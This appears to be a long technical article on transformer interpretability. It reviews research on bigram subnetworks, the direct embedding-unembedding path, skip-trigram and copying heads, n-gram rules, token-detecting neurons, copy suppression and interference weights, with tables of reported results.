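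Chang and Bergen recorded the vectors after each layer for 128,000 tokens and fitted two linear maps for each layer, one back to the original embeddings and one forward to the final vectors before the unembedding. They then used each map's eigenvalues to calculate how far it rotates vectors. A complex eigenvalue a + bi corresponds to a rotation by the angle whose tangent is b/a. For instance, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) has eigenvalues 1 ± i, so it rotates every vector by 45 degrees and makes it 1.41 times as long. Chang and Bergen ignored the changes in length and took the median angle, which would be about 90 degrees for a large random matrix.

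| | Rotation back to the embeddings | Rotation forward to the final vectors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, before the first layer | 0° | 70.5° |
| GPT-2 large, after the first layer | 56.2° | 46.3° |
| Subnetwork of Pythia 160M, before the first layer | 0° | 68.5° |
| Subnetwork of Pythia 160M, after the first layer | 47.0° | 34.5° |

After a single layer, the vectors were closer to the model's output than to its input, both in the full GPT-2 large and in its subnetwork. The effect was weaker in the Pythia 1B subnetwork. As a control, Chang and Bergen used random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each part of the model, and these rotated the vectors much less.

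The subnetwork of Pythia 1B also reproduced the full model's pattern of similarity between layers, as measured by the covariance of their vectors. Both had a sharp break between the embeddings and the first layer, followed by groups of similar layers. The random subnetwork had too few weights to change the vectors much, so all its layers looked alike.

Any network that turns trained embeddings into bigram predictions has to convert one kind of vector into the other somewhere, but it is interesting that the subnetwork does so in the same layer as the full model. Chang and Bergen do not claim that the full model makes a hidden bigram prediction after its first layer, because they know of no reliable way to test this. Applying the unembedding directly to an early layer's vectors often misses information that is there. The tuned lens, a popular alternative, first trains a linear map for each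 layer, but such a map can produce quite good bigram predictions even from the raw embeddings, before any layer has run.

### What the direct path predicts on its own

If the mask removes every weight, the only route from the current token to the logits is the direct path W_U W_E, with layer normalisation in between. (The number of masked parameters equals the number of entries in the weight matrices, which suggests that the bias vectors also stayed in place. These add the same vector for every token, so they can't encode which token follows which.) If the direct path held the model's bigram statistics, this empty subnetwork would already score highly. Chang and Bergen tested this in three models, including a version of GPT-2 small they had helped train for earlier work. The table gives correlations with bigram surprisals.

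| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small (retrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.690 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
| Trained embeddings, no layers | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
| Trained embeddings joined by a linear map | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |
| Best subnetwork | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Best subnetwork, random layers with trained embeddings | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Best subnetwork, everything random | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |

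The direct path alone correlates with the bigram table much less than the subnetworks do. Even its moderate correlations in the two better models may overstate how well it captures word order, because token frequencies alone produce some correlation with the table. GPT-2's direct path also usually gives the highest logit to the current token. This is a serious error for a bigram model, but it barely affects the correlation, because text rarely repeats a token immediately and the measure includes only tokens that actually came next.

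The third row explains much of the gap. Chang and Bergen placed a single d-by-d matrix L between the embedding and the unembedding, so that the table became

W_U L W_E

Fitting L to turn the embeddings into the final vectors of the bigram subnetwork raised the correlation above 0.9 in two of the three models. The embeddings of these models evidently contain most of the bigram information, but in a form that the unembedding can't use directly. In a zero-layer model, training would build L into W_E. A deep model doesn't need this because its first layer can make the conversion, and its later layers may work better with embeddings in another form. When the embedding and unembedding matrices are tied, L also allows the bigram table to treat "Barack Obama" and "Obama Barack" differently.

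### The direct path or the first MLP layer

These results show that W_U W_E is not the complete bigram table of a deep model. However, Elhage and colleagues expected it to supply only the pairs that the other parts of the model leave out. A direct path that supplied only a few thousand such pairs would also correlate poorly across all tokens when measured by itself, so the results are compatible with their expectation.

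A deletion experiment on GPT-2 Small is evidence against an important role for the direct path. In the experiment, reported in *Copy Suppression*, researchers let the first layer run normally and then subtracted the original embedding from the residual stream. This cuts the direct path and also removes the raw embedding from the input to all later layers. The average loss on 3,000 web documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so the direct path can't be supplying much that the rest of this model lacks. The paper treats the output of the first MLP layer as the model's "effective embedding" because later layers rely on it to identify the token.

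GPT-2 Small may be an extreme case because of its tied matrices. The same deletion in a deep model with separate matrices, such as Pythia, would be a fairer test of Elhage's suggestion. In the one-layer model with an MLP that Pearce and colleagues trained, the direct path did hold the clearest bigrams. How much a model relies on the direct path probably depends on how many layers could replace it.

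Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, provide independent evidence that MLP layers readily learn bigrams. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of characters in which a trigger was followed half the time by a character specific to that sequence and half the time by a generic character shared by all sequences. The model could predict the generic character from a stored bigram, but had to look up the specific one in the context. When they removed the second MLP layer from the trained model, it predicted the specific character with a probability of about 0.98, because that layer had stored the bigram while attention had learned the lookup.

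This experiment compares MLP layers with attention but doesn't test the direct path, because Chen and colleagues kept the embedding and unembedding fixed at random values. It also suggests that models store bigrams wherever their architecture has room for them, because a model without MLP layers stored the generic character in a small part of the attention layer's value matrix.

Work on Pythia 1B suggests that bigram predictions do not come from the first MLP layer alone. After "Madrid is located in", the full model gave "the" a probability of 0.50 and "Spain" 0.08. Replacing MLP weights with a low-rank approximation cut "the" to 0.03 and raised "Spain" to 0.30. Earlier work found that this method helped most in the later MLP layers. The first MLP layer may therefore be sufficient for bigram predictions, while later ones still contribute to them in the full model. A sparse mask would not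 reveal this, because the penalty discourages keeping two sets of weights that do the same thing.

### Subnetworks in models with random layers

A more serious problem, shown in the last two rows of the table, is that a trained mask can find a fairly good bigram subnetwork even in a model whose weights are all random. If the embedding and unembedding are trained and only the layers are random, the subnetwork is as good, or nearly as good, as the one found in the fully trained model. Finding a bigram subnetwork is therefore not evidence that training put one in the layers.

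Researchers had known for some years that masks can make networks with random weights perform a task. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes earlier masks that let such networks classify 65.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, where guessing would get 10%, and presents a method that finds better masks. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used the same masking approach in *Break It Down* to look for grammatical subroutines. They warn that if masking worked equally well in random networks, the subnetworks would provide no evidence of what the underlying model had learned.

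Choosing a mask is a way of training a network. In Pythia 1B, choosing a mask without a sparsity penalty involves 805 million yes-or-no choices, one for each weight. The sparse mask keeps only 1.4 million of these weights, but specifying which ones still takes about 15 million bits. For comparison, the linear map L, which comes close to the bigram table without using any of the model's layers, has 4.2 million entries.

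Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, did the reverse and trained only the embeddings and unembeddings around random layers. Two-layer models of width 1,024 solved four artificial tasks perfectly, including ten-digit addition and looking up a value in the context. Random models were much worse at storing arbitrary facts. On a task with 262,144 random associations, one of width 128 memorised 4.5%, compared with 80.5% for a fully trained model. Random layers can therefore support a range of computations once another part of the model adapts to them. In the bigram experiment, the embeddings had already adapted to the data, and the mask only had to connect them.

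Chang and Bergen acknowledge that the trained embeddings account for much of their method's success. They still argue that the subnetworks are not arbitrary sets of weights, first because the correlations are lower at random initialisation, though this is true only when the embeddings are random too. They also argue that the subnetworks reproduce properties of the full model's residual stream, but the random subnetworks they used for comparison had no training. A mask trained on random layers with trained embeddings would be a better control, because it would also have to convert current-token vectors into next-token ones.

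For the same reason, the location of the weights is weak evidence of where the trained model stores bigram statistics. Masks trained on a completely random model also put more weights in the first MLP layer than anywhere else. Chang and Bergen suggest that this may be inherent in the architecture and the loss, perhaps because gradients are larger in early layers. If so, the method would tend to pick the first MLP layer regardless of where the trained model stores these statistics.

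The experiment with random layers used no sparsity penalty, so it does not show how few weights random layers need. Trained layers might reach a correlation of 0.96 with 0.17% of the weights while random layers with the same embeddings need far more. That would show that training had made the bigram computation compact. The decline in efficiency over training is similarly ambiguous, because the embeddings also change between checkpoints.

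### Overlap with the best pruned model

To find out whether these weights matter to the full model, Chang and Bergen trained a second set of masks to reproduce the model's own predictions, instead of the bigram table, with as few weights as possible. When the penalty on the number of weights was strong, the resulting "optimal" subnetworks were more similar to the bigram table than to the full model. Bigram prediction is evidently an efficient way to lower the loss when only a few weights are available.

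The optimal subnetworks also shared many weights with the bigram subnetworks. In Pythia 1B, the optimal subnetwork had only 0.93% of the masked weights but contained 38.0% of the bigram subnetwork. This overlap was 15.3 times what would be expected by chance if each subnetwork kept the same number of weights in each part of the model. In the other models, the factor ranged from 3.8 to 12.7. These factors are hard to compare because the highest possible value depends on the sizes of the subnetworks. It is about 40 for Pythia 1B and about 6 for Pythia 160M. In Pythia 160M, the factor was only 3.8, even though the optimal subnetwork contained 61.4% of the bigram subnetwork.

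The overlap makes it unlikely that the mask's weights are a random choice from many equally good alternatives. It is weaker evidence about how the full model works. Both masks came from the same procedure, started from the same values and arrived at similar predictions, so we should expect some overlap even if the full model computes its predictions in another way.

### Whether the model needs its bigram subnetwork

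In the most direct test, Chang and Bergen set the subnetwork's weights to zero, kept everything else, and measured the loss on 1.2 million tokens of web text. The loss rose drastically, by about as much as when they removed a slightly larger optimal subnetwork, and sometimes by more. Removing a random subnetwork with the same number of weights in each part of the model had almost no effect. GPT-2 large produced only line breaks without its bigram subnetwork, but it still wrote a sensible passage about the "right to be forgotten" in EU law when they removed the random one instead.

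Chang and Bergen conclude that the subnetworks are both necessary and sufficient for basic next-token predictions, but the evidence for necessity and sufficiency concerns different behaviours. The subnetworks are sufficient for bigram predictions, while the ablation shows that they are necessary for producing reasonable text at all. By Chang and Bergen's definition, removing a circuit should ideally remove only its particular function, but the ablated model can only print line breaks, so it has lost much more than its bigram statistics.

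The effective embedding suggests why. If later layers use the first MLP layer's output to identify the current token, damaging that layer removes this input, and grammar, copying and factual recall all fail together. The same weights may both produce bigram predictions and identify the token for the rest of the model, and the increase in loss doesn't show how much of the damage comes from losing each function.

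Random weights are also a weak control, because a few weights in a network can matter far more than the rest. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that setting a handful of individual weights in OLMo-1B to zero multiplied its perplexity by 3,663, which adds 8.2 to the loss. A random selection of 0.17% of a model's weights would almost certainly miss such a handful, while a trained mask might well include it. Ablating the mask's weights would then do enormous damage, whatever the other million weights did.

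Nobody has shown that this happened in the bigram experiments. Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the effect in five models, none of them GPT-2 or Pythia. In five others, removing the weights with the largest values made no measurable difference, so a large value alone does not identify a critical weight. The finding is a reason to use stricter controls, such as a mask of equal size trained for an unrelated behaviour.

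The ablation shows that the model needs the subnetwork, but not that the subnetwork is its only source of bigram statistics. Chang and Bergen say that their subnetworks may not be complete, since other weights in the same model might also be able to produce bigram predictions.

No later study seems to have repeated the experiment with stricter controls or on models larger than a billion parameters. The masks are available. *bigram-subnetworks-pythia-160m*, for example, contains a one or a zero for each masked weight of Pythia 160M. Researchers could use these files to remove the subnetwork a few weights at a time and see whether the damage builds up gradually or comes from a small number of them.

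## Skip-trigrams, copying and n-gram rules in deeper models

Deep language models contain heads that copy tokens and neurons that detect n-grams. Researchers can still read some of these operations from token-by-token tables. But the tables become less complete with each layer, because later heads work on vectors that earlier heads and MLP layers have changed.

### Chains of heads in a two-layer model

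The simplest case is the two-layer attention-only model that Elhage and colleagues took apart in 2021. With its attention weights fixed, the logits are

Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E) + Σ_{g,h} A^g A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^g W_OV^h W_E)

The direct-path and single-head terms have the same form as in a one-layer model. The last sum is new. In each of its terms, a second-layer head g moves information that a first-layer head h has already moved. With 12 heads per layer, there are 24 single-head terms and 144 two-head terms.

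A first-layer head can also influence where a second-layer head attends, by changing the vectors from which the second head computes its queries or keys. Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly each second-layer head reads each first-layer head's output. They found only one substantial link, from a previous-token head to the keys of the induction heads. Most heads did not seem to be linked in this way, so the researchers described them as roughly a larger collection of skip-trigram heads.

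Because of their software error, this diagram showed how much a head's queries use the directions that the previous-token head writes to. An induction head needs exactly this overlap, so the faulty measure highlighted induction and filtered out other interactions between heads. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The explanation of induction heads still holds, but the description of the remaining heads as simple skip-trigram heads is less certain.

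A separate experiment, which the error did not affect, tested how much the chains matter:

1. Run the model and save all its attention weights.
2. Run it again with the saved weights. Save each head's output, but add nothing to the residual stream, so that only the direct path reaches the logits.
3. Run it again, adding the outputs saved in step 2. Each head received only token embeddings in that step, so the logits now include all the single heads but no chains.
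4. Run it once more with the outputs saved in step 3, which include the chains.

The drop in loss from one run to the next measures what each group of terms contributes. The chains contributed little, so Elhage and colleagues concluded that researchers should focus on the direct path and the single heads, especially those in the second layer.

The result is limited evidence about skip-trigrams because the saved attention weights come from the intact model. An induction head therefore counts as a single head here, even though it needs the first layer to find the right position. Chains may also matter more in deeper models because their number grows quickly with depth. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads in 12 layers, which allows 9,504 chains of two.

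### Matching predictions with n-gram rules

Another approach ignores the model's parts and asks whether simple statistics can reproduce its predictions. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, built rules by doing one of three things to each of the last few tokens: keeping it, dropping it, or averaging over all the tokens that could stand in its place. For the context "the tired dog", three of the possible rules are:

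| Rule | Next-token counts come from |
|---|---|
| Keep all three tokens | "the tired dog" |
| Drop "tired" | "the dog" |
| Average over "tired" | "the", then any one token, then "dog" |

Each rule takes its probabilities from relative frequencies in the training text, as a bigram table does.

The third rule is a skip-gram. It resembles the skip-trigram "the … dog C", but its gap has a fixed length, and the rule supplies the whole prediction instead of adding to a logit. There are 13 different rules for up to three tokens of context and 233 for up to six.

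For every prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's and checked whether both had the same most likely token. One model had 160 million parameters and learned from TinyStories. The other had 1.4 billion and learned from Wikipedia. On new text, using up to seven tokens of context, the agreement was:

| Available rules | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
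| Keep, drop and average | 78.0% | 65.0% |
| Keep and drop | 71.1% | 58.3% |
| Ordinary n-grams of any length | 65.6% | 52.8% |
| Only the longest n-gram found in training | 56.7% | 43.9% |

With another measure of closeness, the figures in the top row rise to 78.9% and 67.7%. If the rules may use only the current token, agreement is 30.0% on TinyStories and 24.3% on Wikipedia. Model size made little difference. After one pass through the TinyStories training data, agreement was 77.9% for a model with 160 million parameters and 78.2% for one with 1.4 billion.

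These figures are inflated because Nguyen selected each rule after seeing the transformer's prediction, so a larger set of rules offers more chances of a match. A set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary would always agree with the model. The last row of the table is a fairer test because its rule depends only on the context and the training text, and its agreement is more than 20 points lower. Nguyen calls the rules a description of the predictions, not an explanation, because the method gives no way to predict which rule will fit.

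Two predictions with the same top token can also differ widely in their other probabilities. Turning the best rule's prediction into the transformer's would mean moving an average of 27% of the probability between tokens on TinyStories and 39% on Wikipedia.

Even a perfect match between a rule and a model's predictions would not show how the model makes them. A model could produce the prediction of the rule "the _ dog" with a head that attends two tokens back, with a neuron that detects the pattern, or with many parts that each do something else. The rules are more useful for choosing which predictions to investigate. Nguyen trained five models on the same data in different orders and found that predictions that hardly varied between models were usually close to some n-gram rule, even when the context was rare in training. These stable predictions are probably the best candidates for a statistical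 explanation.

### Neurons that detect tokens and n-grams

Neurons, the individual numbers that an MLP layer computes between its two matrices, could carry out such rules. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied them in OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. An OPT neuron outputs zero unless its input is positive, so it is easy to tell when it is active.

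Voita and her co-authors looked for neurons that act as token detectors. Each detector has a set of up to five tokens. It is active at least 95% of the time when one of them is the current token, and they account for at least 95% of its activity. The tokens are usually variants of one word. The largest model has 5,351 of these neurons, all in the first half of its layers. They make up about 0.2% of its neurons but together cover more than 10,000 tokens, or a fifth of the vocabulary. No layer covers more than about 1,500 tokens, and each covers mostly different tokens from the layers below. They found the same pattern for neurons that respond to particular bigrams and trigrams.

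An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. Multiplying this vector by the unembedding shows which logits it raises. The neuron for "weather" raises "patterns" and "conditions", and one for "school" raises "girl", "boy" and "district". Each of these neurons therefore stores part of a bigram table row. This fits the finding that bigram subnetworks consist mostly of MLP weights, although the neurons are spread over many layers.

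Over 80% of the token detectors also push the residual stream away from the token they detect. For example, the "weather" neuron lowers the logit of "weather". This would be useful in a model like GPT-2, whose direct path usually gives the highest logit to the current token.

Most neurons are not this specific. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) shows that some neurons in the early layers of the Pythia models respond to many unrelated n-grams. One such neuron's activity doesn't identify the n-gram, but the combined activity of several can if each responds to a different set of n-grams.

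The same work found neurons in Pythia 70M that respond to the language of the text. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich et al., 2023) studied one that is active on German text. Fixing it at its average value for English text raised the model's loss on German by more than 10%. Part of the increase came from losing the neuron's direct effect on the logits, since it raises those of common German tokens. The rest came through later neurons that respond to German n-grams only when the German neuron is also active.

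A skip-trigram adds the same amount to a logit whatever else is in the text, except that other tokens compete for attention. A neuron, by contrast, can require two conditions at once. For example, if a neuron receives 1 when its n-gram is present, 1 when the text is German, and a bias of −1.5, its input is 0.5 when both conditions hold and negative otherwise. The n-gram therefore has no effect in English text.

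When Quirke and colleagues fixed the German neuron, the loss more than doubled for 189 German trigrams. They had selected trigrams that depended on the neuron, so the figure does not apply to German n-grams in general. Early in training, the model could already predict these trigrams, and fixing the neuron made almost no difference. Its predictions gradually came to depend on the neuron later, but improved little further. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the extra condition may stop unrelated text from partly activating the n-gram neurons.

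### Heads that copy

Researchers can also compute an OV table for any head in a deep model. The table describes what the head would do if the position it attends to still held the original token's embedding. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) tested how useful these tables are in six models, the largest being Llama-3.1 70B.

They collected token pairs for 20 relations, including copying, copying of names, and country to capital. A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs (s, t) where t is among the most increased tokens in the row for s. For copying, t had to be the top token, or in the top three in the Llama models. A head that scores well on country to capital holds the source and output tokens of many non-copying skip-trigrams, such as "France … Paris".

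Elhelo and Geva compared the scores with the heads' actual outputs on prompts such as "This is a document about England". In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.95 for copying names, about 0.75 for copying in general and 0.85 for mapping a country to its capital. For some relations, the heads' outputs depended more on the surrounding text. The correlation for giving a word's last letter was 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself, and 0.36 in the full context.

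They also switched off the highest-scoring heads for a relation and measured accuracy on questions that require it. Some of the results for one model were:

| Relation | All heads | Without the relation's heads | Without random heads | Other tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.88 |
| Copying names | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90 → 0.92 |
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.90 |
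| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 → 0.63 |

This is good evidence that the OV tables identify heads the model needs. For names and capitals, the damage was also specific, since accuracy on other tasks did not fall. However, the tests cover only half of a skip-trigram. They show what happens once a head attends to "France", but not which destination tokens attend to it.

For some heads, the table is clearer if the token first passes through the first MLP layer, which gives its effective embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "one" into "two". Researchers used this modified table to identify them in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models.

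### A head that suppresses copies

Models can copy a token from the context when a different token should come next. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers of GPT-2 Small predict "love" again, although the saying ends in "war". A copy-suppression head in the eleventh layer attends to the "love" in the prompt and lowers its logit.

The paper *Copy Suppression* shows that the head's attention depends on the token the model is about to predict. The current token here is "and", which has no special connection to "love". To test this from the weights, the researchers replaced the current token's embedding in the QK table with the unembedding vector of a predicted token:

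W_U W_QK MLP₀(W_E)

MLP₀ is the first MLP layer. For 95.72% of predicted tokens, the largest entry in the row belonged to the same token as the source. Because GPT-2 uses weight tying, a head that simply matched similar tokens might also produce this result. Using first-layer outputs on both sides gave a much weaker match, which makes that explanation unlikely. An ordinary QK table of source and current tokens would miss what this head does.

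To find out how much of the head's behaviour the description covers, they deleted everything else it does. They kept only its negative effect on the tokens it attended to, and only for the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. Let D be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions. The share explained is

1 − D(everything but copy suppression deleted) / D(whole effect deleted)

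On ordinary web text, this came to 76.9%. This test is stricter than reading table entries because it covers a broad sample of text instead of a few chosen examples. However, it relies partly on running the model, since the weights alone don't show which tokens the model is predicting at a given point.

When an experiment removes a copying head, copy suppression can also make that head look less important than it is. In the task of choosing between two names, removing the main copying heads leaves the suppressing heads with less to suppress, so they lower the right answer's score by less and the model partly recovers. Copy suppression accounted for 39% of that recovery.

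### Splitting heads into smaller units

Heads with a single, well-defined role like this seem to be the exception, so several groups have tried to replace heads with smaller units. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for each attention layer of Pythia 160M and Llama-3.1 8B. In Pythia, each replacement layer has about 6,000 small heads instead of the original 12, and only the 64 most active contribute at any position.

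Each small head reads one number from the source position and writes in one direction. Leaving out the effects of other layers, its OV table is

OV(a→c) = (w_v · e_a)(u_c · w_o)

where w_v and w_o are the head's value and output vectors. Every source token thus moves the logits in the same direction and differs only in how far. Such a head can boost one fixed group of outputs, as a set of related skip-trigrams would. Copying many different tokens takes many small heads.

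Many of the units have recognisable functions. One completes a repeated phrase when its second half is "you", and others handle surnames, "public static" in Java code, or the names of Apple products. In Llama, some attend from every later position to words about one topic, such as the presidency, which could help the model keep to a suitable vocabulary. For "36 + 62 =", one unit responds when the first number is between 27 and 43, another when it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and a third when it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions.

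About a quarter of the units draw on several of the original heads. The "you" unit, for instance, is divided almost equally between two heads in the same layer. But the units are not fully independent. In Pythia, groups of 64 share their query and key matrices, because giving each unit its own smaller QK part made the substitute much less accurate. Most of the units were never active.

When Jermyn and colleagues grouped their attention features by similar attention patterns, the groups ranged smoothly from small to large. They had expected two kinds of feature, because a skip-trigram needs to move only one dimension of information, while copying needs to move many. Skip-trigrams and copying may therefore be the two ends of a continuum. They also found that some features span layers. Describing two layers together took about half as many active features as describing each separately, at the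 same accuracy.

Their method takes the attention patterns from the original model, so it cannot explain why a head attends where it does, which they call the main remaining problem. In an attempt to break attention scores into simple features, nearly all of the contribution came from around 1,000 features related to induction.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the weights. It decomposes each weight matrix of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into a sum of simple parts, each the product of two vectors. The aim is for as few parts as possible to matter for any given text, and for the output to stay nearly unchanged when the rest are deleted, even if an adversary chooses which of them to delete. The parts in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. One pair links certain forms of "to be" to an earlier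 "it", much like an entry in a QK table, but the pair doesn't belong to any single head.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applied a related method to a GPT-2 Small head that attends to the previous token. Some of the head's parts indicate that the previous token was a name, and others indicate that it was a particular name, such as "John". Editing the parts behind the head's attention scores weakened its attention to previous tokens at many positions, which suggests that those parts control where the head attends.

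Individual heads can still be useful units in some cases, as the copy-suppression head shows. Where several heads share a computation, *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* proposes combining each head's attention pattern with its OV matrix and summing the results across heads before interpreting them.

### Entries that serve no purpose

Even with better units, the tables of connections between them can be hard to read. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that many entries in such tables are by-products of compression. When a model represents more features than it has dimensions, their vectors overlap, so multiplying the matrices out produces connections between unrelated features. The paper calls these interference weights.

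Five features in two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Suppose a model should simply reproduce whichever features are active, and it spaces their vectors evenly around a circle of radius 1. The ideal table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, but the other entries of the actual table are the same 0.31 and −0.81 as in the example with five artificial heads. A bias of −0.31, followed by replacing negative numbers with zero, removes the errors as long as only one feature is active:

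| Active features | Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum from the table | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 | Output | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | Sum from the table | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | Output | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When features 1 and 3 occur together, the model outputs only feature 2, which is absent. If this combination is rare, the error hardly affects the loss, and the benefit of compression outweighs it.

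Skip-trigram bugs have a different cause but a similar consequence for a reader. Some entries affect the logits without helping the model. Both problems can easily arise because OV tables have low rank.

Olah and colleagues give two ways to define interference. One compares an entry with the value it would have in a model with enough dimensions for every feature. The other removes the entry and checks whether the loss gets worse. Both take too much computation for a large model, because the number of entries grows with the square of the number of features. Training the same small model twice from different starting points takes less computation and offers a clue. The useful weights agreed between the two runs, while the interference weights were unrelated.

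A weight's size alone doesn't reliably show whether it is useful. Useful and useless weights overlapped in size in some of the small models studied, and apparently in a real one-layer language model. In a table with 2.5 billion entries, if the interference followed a normal distribution, roughly 79,000 entries would lie more than four standard deviations above the average by chance. A researcher who listed the largest entries could find many that look like skip-trigrams but do nothing useful.

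Anthropic designed its diagrams of individual computations largely to avoid this problem. When researchers study a single text, they can ignore most of the table and follow just the active features. But each diagram explains only one prediction, whereas a table covers every possible input. Olah and colleagues think interference may be the main obstacle to understanding a whole model from its weights.

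They suspect, but are not fully convinced, that alignment researchers could mostly ignore interference weights if they could be identified. The weights are real connections, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. An unusual text could also activate features that rarely occur together, as in the last row of the table above.
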